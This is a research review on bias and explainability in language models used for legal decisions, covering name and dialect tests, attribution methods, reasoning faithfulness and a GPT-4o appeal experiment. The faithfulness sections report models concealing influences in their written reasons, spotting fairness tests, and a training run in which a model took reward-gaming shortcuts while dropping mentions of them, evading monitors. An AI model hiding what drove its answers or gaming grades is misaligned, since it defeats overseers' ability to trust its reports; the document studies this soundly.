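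Counting significant effects is a questionable way to compare models, because a noisy model can be as biased as a steady one but show fewer significant effects. When Hu and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, Phi 4 went from 39 significant effects to 12, while the share of answers that changed rose from 17% to 77%. They acknowledge that randomness may only be hiding the bias. The same problem may affect their finding that more accurate models are more biased, if the accurate models were also less noisy.

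None of the models sentenced accurately. On average, their sentences differed from the real ones by 65 months. The study also reports that errors were larger for some groups than for others in 14 of 15 models. But it measures error against the real sentence in the original case, and nobody knows what sentence the court would have given in the altered one. The models also tended to be too harsh, so any attribute that lengthened their sentences would usually increase the measured error. This test therefore adds less evidence of bias than it seems to.

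### Name changes in newer models

Tests of more recent models have found much smaller effects when only a name or a stated identity changes. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 models short invented cases from ten fields, including hiring, lending and criminal justice. In one case, a first-time offender with two grams of marijuana was named either James Smith or Jamal Washington, and the model had to recommend a diversion program, probation or prison.

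Changing identities altered 3.7% of answers in criminal justice and 0.9% in a separate category on the merits of legal cases. Both are below 5%, the rate at which answers changed after trivial edits to punctuation or single words. This null result is encouraging but weak. Each model was given only about ten criminal cases of this type, so the 3.7% represents about four changed answers in total, and the confidence interval extends up to 9.1%. The 5% threshold also seems too high for the steadiest models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which changed only 1.3% of its answers across all tests.

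The researchers then built 200 pairs from the charges, ages and prior offenses of real American defendants, using a dataset about COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. GPT-5.2 changed its answer in 7.5% of these pairs. The confidence interval, 4.6% to 12.0%, includes the 5% rate for trivial edits. Basu and Chakraborty report how often answers changed but not which group got the harsher ones, so the result suggests possible inconsistency but doesn't show bias against any group.

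The same study found more sensitivity to status than to identity. Averaged over all ten fields, 5.8% of answers changed when the text attributed a claim to a more or less prestigious source, compared with 2.2% for identity. In criminal justice, the figure for prestige was only 2.8%. The source may also be relevant, because a reader may have good reason to trust one expert more than another. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that language models showed less of the halo effect than people did, where a person's prestige leads others to judge them more favorably in unrelated respects. However, the models showed more of the "virtuous victim" effect, where someone seems more moral for having been wronged.

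The most careful null result comes from outside the law. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, ranked, and accepted or rejected people in hiring, lending and medical triage, where only names signaled race and gender. None of the 36 preplanned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. The gap in shortlisting rates was 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.2. Black-sounding names were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was also not significant after the correction.

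The study reports what it could have missed. Its hiring data rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in an earlier study of charitable aid, but its lending and triage data don't. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any difference between groups, or more, so an audit that doesn't rotate the order of candidates could mistake an effect of position for an effect of race.

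When several applications differed only in the applicants' names and the researchers later asked the models what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They ranked these applicants equally, but they also did so when applicants differed only in a hobby. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the applicants' qualifications too, the models volunteered that description only 2% of the time, and the researchers still detected no effect of race. A current model would probably also identify a sentence like "Defendant is female" at the start of a criminal case as a sign of a test.

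*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) did find an effect when it compared GPT-4.1's answers with and without information about race and gender. The log-odds of the model's answer shifted by an average of 3.85 in absolute value, enough to multiply or divide the odds by about 47. The answers also systematically favored some groups over others. GPT-4.1 is older than the models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested, but the tasks also differ, so the difference in results can't yet be attributed to better training.

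A model may also treat defendants differently because it has been told to play someone who would. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models act as jurors with assigned biographies and political leanings in 500 invented criminal cases. The simulated jurors were generally harsher toward defendants from the opposite background and more lenient toward those from a similar one. The models can therefore imitate a preference for one's own group, which matters to lawyers who rehearse trials with simulated juries, but the study doesn't show what the models would do if told to apply the law impartially. In the versions that included a courtroom statement, the defendant's words changed along with the background, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of identity.

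A more basic limitation of using names as a test is that a name rarely indicates only one attribute, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out. A name may suggest class, age or religion as well as race, and a model may not detect the intended attribute at all.

### Convictions by dialect

A defendant's way of speaking can reveal identity without a name or label. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested this with texts in African American English and Standard American English. Some pairs had the same meaning in both dialects, while others reflected the topics people actually write about. The prompts never stated the speaker's race. The models had to convict or acquit a hypothetical defendant in one task and choose between life imprisonment and death in another.

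The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that all the models tested were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death. Larger models, and those trained with human feedback, had less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice based on dialect. A model that speaks politely about a group may therefore not judge its members fairly.

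The researchers acknowledge that the verdict tasks were artificial. A real court would have evidence about the crime, which might reduce the effect of dialect. The models were also old. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* lists GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Later studies show that the prejudice persisted in newer models, although they measured opinions about speakers, not verdicts. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with both names and dialect. The models called people hireable 3 percentage points more often for Black names than for white ones, but 31 points less often for texts in African American English than for the same content in Standard American English. All 19 models showed both differences.

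The models were also 69 points less likely to judge the dialect speaker educated, and 15 points more likely to find anger in a dialect text. Either judgment could hurt a defendant or a witness. But the education result comes from only 15 pairs of short texts, which the researcher made by applying a list of dialect features. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns that synthetic examples miss features of real dialect. That study used authentic texts and found that all six of its models preferred to continue them in Standard American English.

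In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 real tweets in African American English, along with human-written Standard American English versions, on traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The gap in ratings between the dialects was wider when a model saw both versions together than when it rated them separately. A court often has to choose between two witnesses, so testing each statement alone could understate the bias. Naming the dialect widened the gap further, contrary to the earlier finding that overt prejudice had become weaker.

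The penalty against the dialect may arise at several stages of training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that filters disproportionately remove African American English from training text, and that the reward models used in later training tend to score it lower. Developers can also notice and correct unequal treatment of names more easily than of dialect. Törnberg suggests this could explain why the models favor minority names in hiring while penalizing the dialect.

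It remains unclear whether a current model would convict someone because of dialect. Finding that names have no effect doesn't settle the question. A direct test would present the same testimony in both dialects, alongside realistic evidence, and compare the verdicts.

### Why deleting the name is not enough

Removing names and identity words before the model sees a case may not hide a party's identity, because other details, called proxies, can reveal the same information. Suppose a defendant is equally likely to belong to either of two groups, and the file contains three independent details, such as a neighborhood, a school and a turn of phrase, each three times as common in one group as in the other. Together they make that group 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as likely, which is a probability of 96%. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of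 nine open-weight models in which the prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after identifying information had been removed.

Deleting every proxy would remove relevant facts from the case file. A neighborhood may be where the crime took place, and a turn of phrase may be part of a confession. Translating testimony into standard English can change its meaning. In African American English, "he be at the store" means that he is usually there, not that he is there now, and an alibi could depend on the difference. Removing a defendant's age would prevent a court from applying the rules for minors.

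Adversarial training, which instead tries to remove the information from inside the model, helped little in the FairLex experiments. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the gap on some traits when the model saw the tweets separately, but the improvement did not hold consistently when it saw them side by side. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that adjusting a model's internal numbers while it runs shifted its preference for standard English more than prompting or fine-tuning did. Neither study tested whether the change would carry over to legal decisions.

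Basu and Chakraborty had the language model read the case and fill in a short form, and a fixed program then computed the decision from the form. For criminal cases, the form covered the type and severity of the charge, the prior record and the strength of the evidence. Over all ten fields, the share of answers that changed fell from 5.5% to zero for Kimi-K2.5 and from 5.3% to 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median reduction for nine models was 49%. The share stayed at 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 3.7% to 6.2% for GPT-5.2, probably because GPT-5.2 filled in the form inconsistently.

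The averages also obscure a failure in university admissions. Positive or negative wording changed none of the models' answers when they decided freely, but it changed 16.3% when they used the form. A model that has to choose between "strong" and "weak" may be close to the boundary, where a small change in the description can change its choice and therefore the program's decision.

A fixed form can make decisions more consistent without making them better. In a criminal case, a form with those four entries would have nowhere to record self-defense or duress, and the entry for the strength of the evidence could still depend on how a witness speaks.

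## How to find out what a model decided from

A fixed program computes the decision from a few entries in the form that Basu and Chakraborty tested, so anyone can see what the decision depended on. When a language model outputs the verdict itself, researchers have to infer what the model used. They have mostly relied on attribution scores, passages that legal experts marked as relevant, and the reasons a model writes. Any of these can make a model look better or worse than it is.

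### Attribution scores and the court's own citations

Strasbourg judgments often refer to the facts by paragraph number, as in "see paragraphs 2 and 4". In 2021 Chalkidis and colleagues used software to collect these references and treated the cited paragraphs as a substitute for an expert rationale. On average, the court had cited about 31% of the paragraphs in a test case.

Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, compared the citations with what a model seemed to rely on. They fine-tuned Legal-BERT to classify each article of the Convention, in each case, as not alleged, alleged and violated, or alleged but not violated. They then scored every paragraph with integrated gradients, which Santosh and colleagues had also used, and with contrastive explanation, which tries to show why a model gave one answer instead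 of a particular alternative. For the contrastive scores, they masked one paragraph at a time and measured how far the model's internal numbers moved along the direction that separates the two answers.

The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the scores and the court's citations, where 0 means no relationship.

| Article in the case | Integrated gradients | Contrastive explanation | Random scores |
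|---|---|---|---|
| Not alleged | −0.036 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Alleged and violated | −0.003 | 0.088 | −0.016 |
| Alleged, not violated | 0.018 | 0.094 | 0.045 |

A perfect method would get a correlation of about 0.8 here, not 1, because the court either cites a paragraph or doesn't, while the scores rank all of them. The 0.094 is based on too little data to distinguish it from zero. The 0.088 is statistically significant but tiny. It means a randomly chosen cited paragraph has a higher score than a randomly chosen uncited one about 55% of the time. Even this weak link may not be stable, because when the researchers grouped the contrastive scores by the model's own answer instead of the true one, the correlation for "violated" became slightly negative (−0.047 or −0.065, depending on the alternative).

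Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that such models are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning. The correlations are weak evidence for this, though it could well be true given how much models that predict European Court of Human Rights decisions have relied on paragraph numbers and stock phrases.

This model was often wrong. It correctly labelled only 87 of the 842 articles in the test set that an applicant had alleged and the court had found not violated. It labelled most of the others "not alleged". The court's citations can't be expected to explain a wrong answer. They can't explain a correct "not alleged" either, because the court had no reason to discuss an article that nobody had raised.

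The methods may also misidentify what the model used. Masking one paragraph at a time, like masking single words, misses facts that are repeated elsewhere in the text. Integrated gradients can give a negative score to a paragraph that pushes the model away from its answer. Courts cite facts on both sides, so if the method adds up positive and negative scores, it will rank some of the cited facts last.

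The court's citations are a poor standard. Chalkidis and colleagues compared them with the paragraphs their lawyer had marked and found that the citations were incomplete. The citations also included paragraphs cited for technical reasons, such as a statement that the national court had rejected the applicant's allegations. The list of cited paragraphs covers the whole judgment, so a paragraph cited only in the discussion of family life also counts as correct for fair trial. The court's citations are also hard to predict. A model that Chalkidis and colleagues trained specifically to select the cited paragraphs had an R-precision of 43.1%, compared with 30.2% for random selection. Since even that model did badly, a low score for a model trained only on outcomes isn't very informative.

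### Checking a score by deleting text

When attribution scores highlight different paragraphs from those the court cited, masking text can help to show why. One could mask the paragraphs with the highest scores, then, in separate tests, the paragraphs the court cited and the same number of randomly chosen paragraphs. If masking the highest-scoring paragraphs changes the most predictions, the scores are probably right and the model uses other grounds than the court. If masking the cited paragraphs has a larger effect, the attribution method has missed text that the model uses.

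Chalkidis and colleagues had done part of this with their 2021 models, comparing predictions from the paragraphs a model had selected with predictions from the rest. For their best model, micro-F1 was 72.8 with the full text, 70.5 with the selected paragraphs, and 55.9 with the other 70% of the text. Random guessing scored 30.8. The selected paragraphs clearly mattered to the predictions, although the remaining ones also supported a fairly good prediction. The comparison is imperfect because the model had already mixed some information between paragraphs before the masking.

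The same model's selections matched the lawyer's only moderately (53.6%), so a model can depend on the paragraphs it picks even when a lawyer would have picked others. The lawyer added that part of what he had marked could often be enough to justify an allegation, so leaving out some of his paragraphs isn't necessarily an error.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also used concept erasure, which changes a model's internal numbers until a simple classifier can no longer detect from them whether a case involves a certain legal concept. If the model's predictions depend on that concept, erasing it should make them worse. The researchers erased 27 kinds of legal argument and legal factor, one at a time, and found no significant effect.

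This result is less informative than it sounds because, for 11 of the 20 legal factors, the classifier had not correctly identified a single test case before the erasure. Either Legal-BERT had never represented those factors or the classifier couldn't find them, so there was little to erase. The test sets were also very small, apparently about 32 cases for the factors and 22 for the arguments.

The study's summary is also confusing. According to the summary, F1 fell by at most 0.26, which would be a large loss on a scale from 0 to 1. That number seems to be the difference between a score of 0.13 on one set of cases and 0.39 on the other. Erasure barely changed the score on the set that started at 0.39.

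### When experts disagree about relevance

An expert's markings avoid the problems of court citations, but they may depend on which expert is used. Chalkidis and colleagues had only one lawyer, so their study can't show how well a second lawyer would have scored against the first. Xu and colleagues had two, whose agreement was low (average kappa 0.24).

That average covers 76 pairs of a case and an alleged article. Kappa ranged from −0.03 to 0.56, and was below zero in three pairs and above 0.4 in 13. The texts averaged 2,764 words, of which one specialist marked 485 on average and the other 373. At those averages, a kappa of 0.24 means that both specialists marked roughly 150 of the same words, compared with about 65 expected by chance.

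Xu and colleagues looked for features of the cases that went with low agreement:

- Agreement was lower when the article was the right to a fair trial, which has many separate parts. The specialists knew that the applicant had invoked the article but not which part.
- It was also lower for secondary complaints that the Court's database had left out. In both of these groups the average kappa was 0.15 or less, compared with more than 0.25 for the other pairs.
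- Cases with more paragraphs had lower agreement (r = −0.27).

The researchers had expected less agreement when the specialists predicted different outcomes or when the Strasbourg judges had been divided, but agreement was higher in both situations. The specialists suggested that one reason was that they picked the same facts and interpreted them differently. They also seem to have usually predicted the same outcome, though often from different words, since the averages imply that their predictions differed in only about ten of the 76 pairs. (The paper's definition of this variable is probably reversed, because taken literally it would mean that they agreed on the outcome only about one time in eight.)

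Some of this disagreement comes from the wording of the task and would shrink with a more precise question, such as whether the trial took too long. The law also contributes, because the Convention is abstract and more than one line of argument can support the same judgment.

A model can score above 0.24, because it can agree with each expert more than the experts agree with each other. Suppose 150 of a text's 1,000 words are relevant. Two experts each mark 150 words, of which 85 are relevant and 65 are not. If their mistakes are independent, they will have about 53 marked words in common, which gives a kappa of 0.24. A model that marked exactly the 150 relevant words would share 85 with each expert, and its kappa with either would be 0.49.

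If two equally reliable experts agree at r and their errors are independent, a perfect model agrees with each of them at √r. The models Xu and colleagues tested scored about 0.12 and 0.10, roughly half the experts' agreement with each other and less than a quarter of what a perfect model could have scored.

The calculation assumes that there is one correct set of relevant words. If two different readings of a case are both legally sound, a model could match one expert perfectly and the other at only 0.24, and the lower score should not count against it. The experts could also make the same mistakes. Both read a summary written by court staff, and if it overemphasized a minor event, both may have marked that event. Their agreement would then overstate their reliability.

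With more experts, a low correlation would be much stronger evidence against a model. If five experts agreed with each other at 0.24, and each word's score was the number of experts who marked it, a perfect model's correlation with those scores would be about 0.78. A low correlation still wouldn't be proof, because an attribution method has to estimate which words the model relied on. Xu and colleagues used integrated gradients, which has the problems described above.

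### Planting a hint

One can also ask a language model for its reasons, or read the long text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. This written reasoning does not necessarily show what the answer depended on. Researchers call it "faithful" if it does.

One way to test this is to plant a hint. The researcher asks a question, then asks it again with an added cue that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue presumably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the written reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, defines the faithfulness rate as

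faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. Some hints attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, to the model itself in an earlier conversation, or to a stolen answer key. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The faithfulness rate, the share of these changed answers for which the model acknowledged the hint, ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't consistently better. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%.

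By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. This matters in a legal setting because a litigant would normally see only the final answer.

The percentages depend a lot on how one decides whether a text acknowledges the hint. Young's main results use Claude Sonnet 4 for this, which gives 69.7% overall. A combination of keywords and three other models gives 82.6% and moves Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first. In 2025, Chen and colleagues (a different team from the others of that name) reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints.

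Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. Young used each hint in 5,976 runs, and the hint about an earlier answer produced only 650 switches. If simply asking again had moved 2% of answers to the hinted option, that would account for about 120 of the 650, and an honest explanation of those switches could not have mentioned the hint. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so the study can't rule this out.

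Models that grade other texts have done worse on similar tests. *The Silent Judge* (2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini to choose between two answers or stories, each labelled with who had written it or when. It reports that the labels shifted the verdicts, by 16% for GPT-4o in one test of dates, and that no justification mentioned them. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that age labels strongly affected verdicts, but the models hardly ever acknowledged this. A few models often mentioned ethnicity labels, although these barely affected their verdicts. Someone checking the written reasons for bias would therefore have suspected ethnicity rather than age. Human judges can also leave an influence out of their reasons, which is relevant to the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran gave to GPT.

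### Unfaithful or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that planted-hint tests do not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A model that doesn't mention a hint may still have written down most of what it did. Any short text has to leave out much of what happens inside a large network.

The researchers ran their own planted-hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed to mention the hint. The researchers then replaced each of those texts with three dots and let the model answer again. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers.

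They also sampled up to 128 reasoning texts per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of sampled texts that ended in the hinted answer, c is how many of those mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n texts. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, the formula's value came close to 0.9 at k = 16. For hints hidden in metadata or in the formatting, taking more samples hardly raised it.

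A litigant gets only one set of reasons, so the 0.9 for sixteen texts overstates how likely they would be to see the hint mentioned. If each text had the same independent chance of mentioning it, a chance of 13.4% would be enough to produce that figure, because 1 − (1 − 0.134)¹⁶ = 0.9.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of the model's reasoning false, and this matters to anyone who wants to understand how the model works. It is a weaker defense in court, because reasons that omit something that changed the verdict are defective even if everything in them is accurate.

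### Training against bad reasons

Penalizing a model whenever its reasoning mentions an improper consideration may teach it to act on the consideration without mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. A shortcut here is a way to get a good grade without doing the task properly, not a spurious correlation.

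Over the same run, solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26% more common, while words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have seen what looked like a large improvement. If the 26% increase reflects the number of actual shortcuts, silent ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1).

This was one small run that didn't produce a released model, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end. But mentions didn't decline in a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, so the pressure probably caused the decline. If a developer penalized a legal model for writing that the victim was a judge, the model could similarly stop mentioning the victim's occupation while still basing its verdicts on it.

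Buyers of legal software can't yet look up how faithful a model's reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but they measure and report faithfulness differently.

### Written reasons in legal cases

Few studies have planted irrelevant hints in legal tasks. Most legal studies so far have changed the law or the facts of a case instead. Young's questions were spread evenly over 57 subjects, so about sixteen were probably on law, but Young doesn't report the results for those separately.

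The most relevant study is *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026). It told seven open models to name the rule or precedent they relied on, then replaced that rule or precedent and checked whether the verdict changed. For example, a model had to decide from the facts of a Strasbourg case whether the state had violated Article 8, on private and family life. It then got the same facts and had to decide about Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment.

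The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed when the authority changed in 30% to 76.7% of the cases from Strasbourg and the US Supreme Court. On a task about confidentiality agreements, where the researchers replaced the obligation in question, verdicts changed 43.3% to 50% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that a model naming an authority is poor evidence that its verdict depends on it.

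Comparing those percentages is misleading, though, because a perfect model wouldn't change every verdict. If the state violated neither article, the answer should be "no violation" both times. In the confidentiality test, the correct answer changed in only 12 of the 30 cases, so a perfect model would have scored 40%, lower than any of the models tested.

Sadhu and colleagues deal with this by also reporting separately the 12 cases in which the verdict should have changed. It changed in 50% to 66.7% of them. This is better evidence of a problem, but the models may just have made mistakes. If a model answers each question correctly with probability a, and its errors on the two questions are independent, its two verdicts will differ with probability a² + (1 − a)². The models' accuracy on this task was between 57.7% and 76.7%, which gives 51% to 64%, close to the observed range. A model that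 always used the named clause but often misapplied it would therefore produce the same result as one that sometimes ignored it.

In another test, similar to Arvin's, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a cited American precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and at most 21.7% of answers changed. They acknowledge that this low rate isn't necessarily a fault, because the surrounding text may contain enough information about the precedent to answer the question.

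The study also tried to find out when each model settled on a verdict. At the end of every sentence, the researchers converted the model's internal numbers into a provisional verdict, then looked for the point after which it stayed the same. In the Strasbourg cases, the models always named the article before that point. But the prompt required them to name it, and they generally did so in their first sentence, which left almost no time to settle on a verdict earlier.

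The study is good evidence that a model can name the right rule and still apply it badly, but weak evidence that models ignore the rules they name. Sadhu and colleagues also cite Jambula's *FACET* (2026), which changed the facts of American tort cases and checked whether the factors a model said it relied on changed too. Moderately standard factors changed but the most standard ones did not, perhaps because a model lists the textbook factors whether or not the facts support them.

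### A better test

A convincing test would change the input and check what happens to the verdict, because attribution scores and the model's written reasons cannot be trusted without that check. The test also needs a fixed legal question and several experts who decide in advance how each change should affect the verdict.

For complaints about prison conditions, researchers could ask whether the conditions in a certain cell between two dates breached Article 3, under the case law of a given year. Asking only whether there was a violation of Article 3 would be too broad, since the article also covers beatings and deportation. Five lawyers who haven't seen the judgment or the model's answer would then read each case and a list of possible edits. One edit might enlarge the cell from two square meters per prisoner to six, and another might change the prisoner's occupation from teacher to plumber.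 Each lawyer would say whether each edit should change the result. If the lawyers disagreed about an edit, the researchers would report it separately and not count the model's response to it as an error.

The model would first decide every case several times without edits, to measure how often its verdict changes by chance, and would then decide the case with each edit. If the model relied on the occupation, its verdict would change more often when the occupation was edited than between unedited runs. Detecting small effects requires many cases. If verdicts changed 5% of the time by chance and 8% of the time after the occupation was edited, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points with 200 cases, so the test could easily miss the effect. With 1,000 cases it would be about 1.1 points.

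Where changing the occupation reliably changed the verdict over repeated runs, the researchers could also check whether the model's written reasons mentioned the occupation. The lawyers' labels would be the wrong standard for a forecasting tool, because the real judges might respond to the occupation too. Researchers would have to estimate the occupation's effect on judges from many decided cases or from experiments with judges.

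Attribution scores would still be useful for choosing the edits. If a method gives a high score to a paragraph number or to another prisoner's conduct, that is a good reason to change that text and see whether the model's output changes.

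## A war crimes appeal decided by judges, students and language models

Changing one fact at a time can show what a model responds to, but not whether human judges would respond to it too. Researchers can't have a court decide a real case again with a more likeable defendant, so some have recruited judges for experiments. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave language models an appeal that American judges and law students had already decided in such experiments. The versions of the appeal differed in the precedent, which a judge may consider, and in how sympathetic the defendant was, which generally shouldn't affect the decision.

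### The appeal

*Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) describes an experiment based on a case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the Former Yugoslavia. Momčilo Perišić, the highest-ranking officer of the Yugoslav army, had supported the Bosnian Serb army, which attacked Muslim civilians. The trial judges convicted him in 2011 of aiding and abetting its crimes. The appeals judges reversed the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his support toward the crimes. The experiment focused on whether the law requires such proof.

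Each participant played an appeals judge and received the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeals decision. Two things varied:

- **Defendant:** Ante Horvat, a fictional Croat, regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a fictional Serb, publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.
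- **Precedent:** The *Šainović* decision of 2014 says that specific direction is not required, which supports the conviction. The *Vasiljević* decision of 2004 says that it is required, which supports reversing it.

The case had four versions, and each participant decided one. The US federal judges had 55 minutes. Law professors surveyed predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools.

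Posner and Saran ran the same four versions with GPT-4o. The model could take in only 128,000 tokens at once, but the trial judgment had about 229,000 and the precedents averaged 54,000, so it first summarized both documents. It received everything else in full. They then told it to act as an appeals judge at the tribunal, affirm or reverse the conviction, and give its reasons in a paragraph. They ran each version 25 times at a temperature of 0.7 with different seeds, which are numbers meant to fix a model's random choices.

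### Who affirmed the conviction

Posner and Saran plot the share of each group that affirmed. The differences and regression results they report imply these numbers:

| Defendant | Precedent | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | For conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | For conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Against conviction | 83% | 60% | 80% |
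| Unsympathetic | Against conviction | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The largest gap between GPT-4o and the judges is in the first row, where the precedent supported convicting a sympathetic man. GPT-4o affirmed in all 25 runs, a rate 60 percentage points higher than the judges'.

A regression estimated the effects of precedent and the defendant's sympatheticness separately. Replacing the precedent for conviction with the one against it lowered the affirmance rate by 22 percentage points for GPT-4o and 32 points for students. The judges' rate rose by an estimated 15 points, which was not statistically significant. Making the defendant unsympathetic raised the judges' rate by 35 points and barely changed the students' rate. GPT-4o's rate fell by 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

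None of the written reasons in any group mentioned sympathy. GPT-4o referred to precedent in 99% of its rationales and never to policy. Judges referred to precedent in 61% and policy in 16%, while students referred to each in 63%. Three judges voted to reverse although they gave reasons for affirming, and Spamann and Klöhn later corrected those votes in their data. GPT-4o made no such mistake, but unlike the judges, it had no one-hour limit.

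### Thirty-one judges and one model

The judges' percentages fit affirmance counts of 4 out of 10, 7 out of 7, 5 out of 6 and 7 out of 8. If these counts are right, only eight judges reversed, and six of them were given the sympathetic defendant and the precedent for conviction. Among the 17 judges given that precedent, all six reversals would involve the sympathetic defendant about 2% of the time by chance alone. That is reasonable evidence of an effect, but it comes from very few people.

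The sympathy explanation fits the other half of the data poorly. Five of the six judges who had the sympathetic defendant and a precedent supporting reversal affirmed, even though this combination gave them the best excuse to help him. Posner and Saran call this result anomalous and suggest that the small sample may explain it. The two defendants also differ in nationality, so some of the effect could be a reaction to the unsympathetic defendant being a Serb rather than to his lack of remorse.

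The size of the effect is uncertain too. In 2016, Spamann and Klöhn reported a gap of 45 percentage points between the two defendants, based on 32 judges. The counts above give about 37 points, probably because the later data leave out one judge and include the corrected votes.

A departure from the precedent was not necessarily a legal error. The earlier decisions were persuasive rather than binding, so an appeals judge who found *Šainović* unconvincing could lawfully reverse. The defendant's character may also have some relevance. Posner and Saran point out that a judge could take remorse as a sign that the defendant lacked the required state of mind during the war. Neither the judges nor GPT-4o gave this reason, but a judge may leave out a reason that influenced the decision.

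Running GPT-4o 25 times is more like asking one person 25 times than like asking 25 judges. Posner and Saran accept this, and treat their significance tests as a measure of how consistently GPT-4o responds. When they repeated the experiment with the same seeds, 24 of the 100 outcomes changed. The rates in the table predict about 20 changes if the seeds had no effect, so the seeds seem to have done very little to make the outcomes repeatable. Nearly all of the expected changes are in the two versions with the precedent against conviction, where the outcome for a real defendant would depend partly on luck.

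GPT-4o may also be biased toward affirming. It upheld 76% of the convictions when the only precedent it was given supported reversal, so it did not follow precedent strictly. Appeals courts affirm most of the decisions they review, and the model could have learned this pattern from its training text. Affirming a particular conviction because of that pattern would be a shortcut.

### What sways human judges

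Larger experiments support the finding that a precedent can have little influence. *Judges in the Lab* (2021) had 299 judges from seven countries decide a similar international criminal appeal. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than that of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant.

A strong precedent may influence judges more than a weak one. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave each of 48 judges in China one of three precedents. The judges reversed the conviction 60% of the time when the precedent strongly favored the defendant, compared with 18% when it weakly favored him and 14% when it weakly disfavored him. The American experiment used weak precedents, so it doesn't show that American judges would ignore a strong one.

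Only 29% of the Chinese judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite most earlier decisions, which probably explains much of this. The American judges' reasons left out an influence the law excludes, while the Chinese judges' reasons often left out precedent, which most lawyers elsewhere would consider a legitimate influence. Training a model on either group's written reasons would therefore omit part of what influenced the decisions.

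Other experiments have also found that sympathy affects judges' rulings. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) showed this by giving judges hypothetical cases that differed in how appealing a litigant was. But Holste and Spamann (2023) point out in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that large unexplained variation in judgments does not prove that judges disregard the law, because the variation could come from the law as well as from other influences. Few studies have tested the law's effect directly, and Holste and Spamann describe the effect found so far as "puzzlingly weak".

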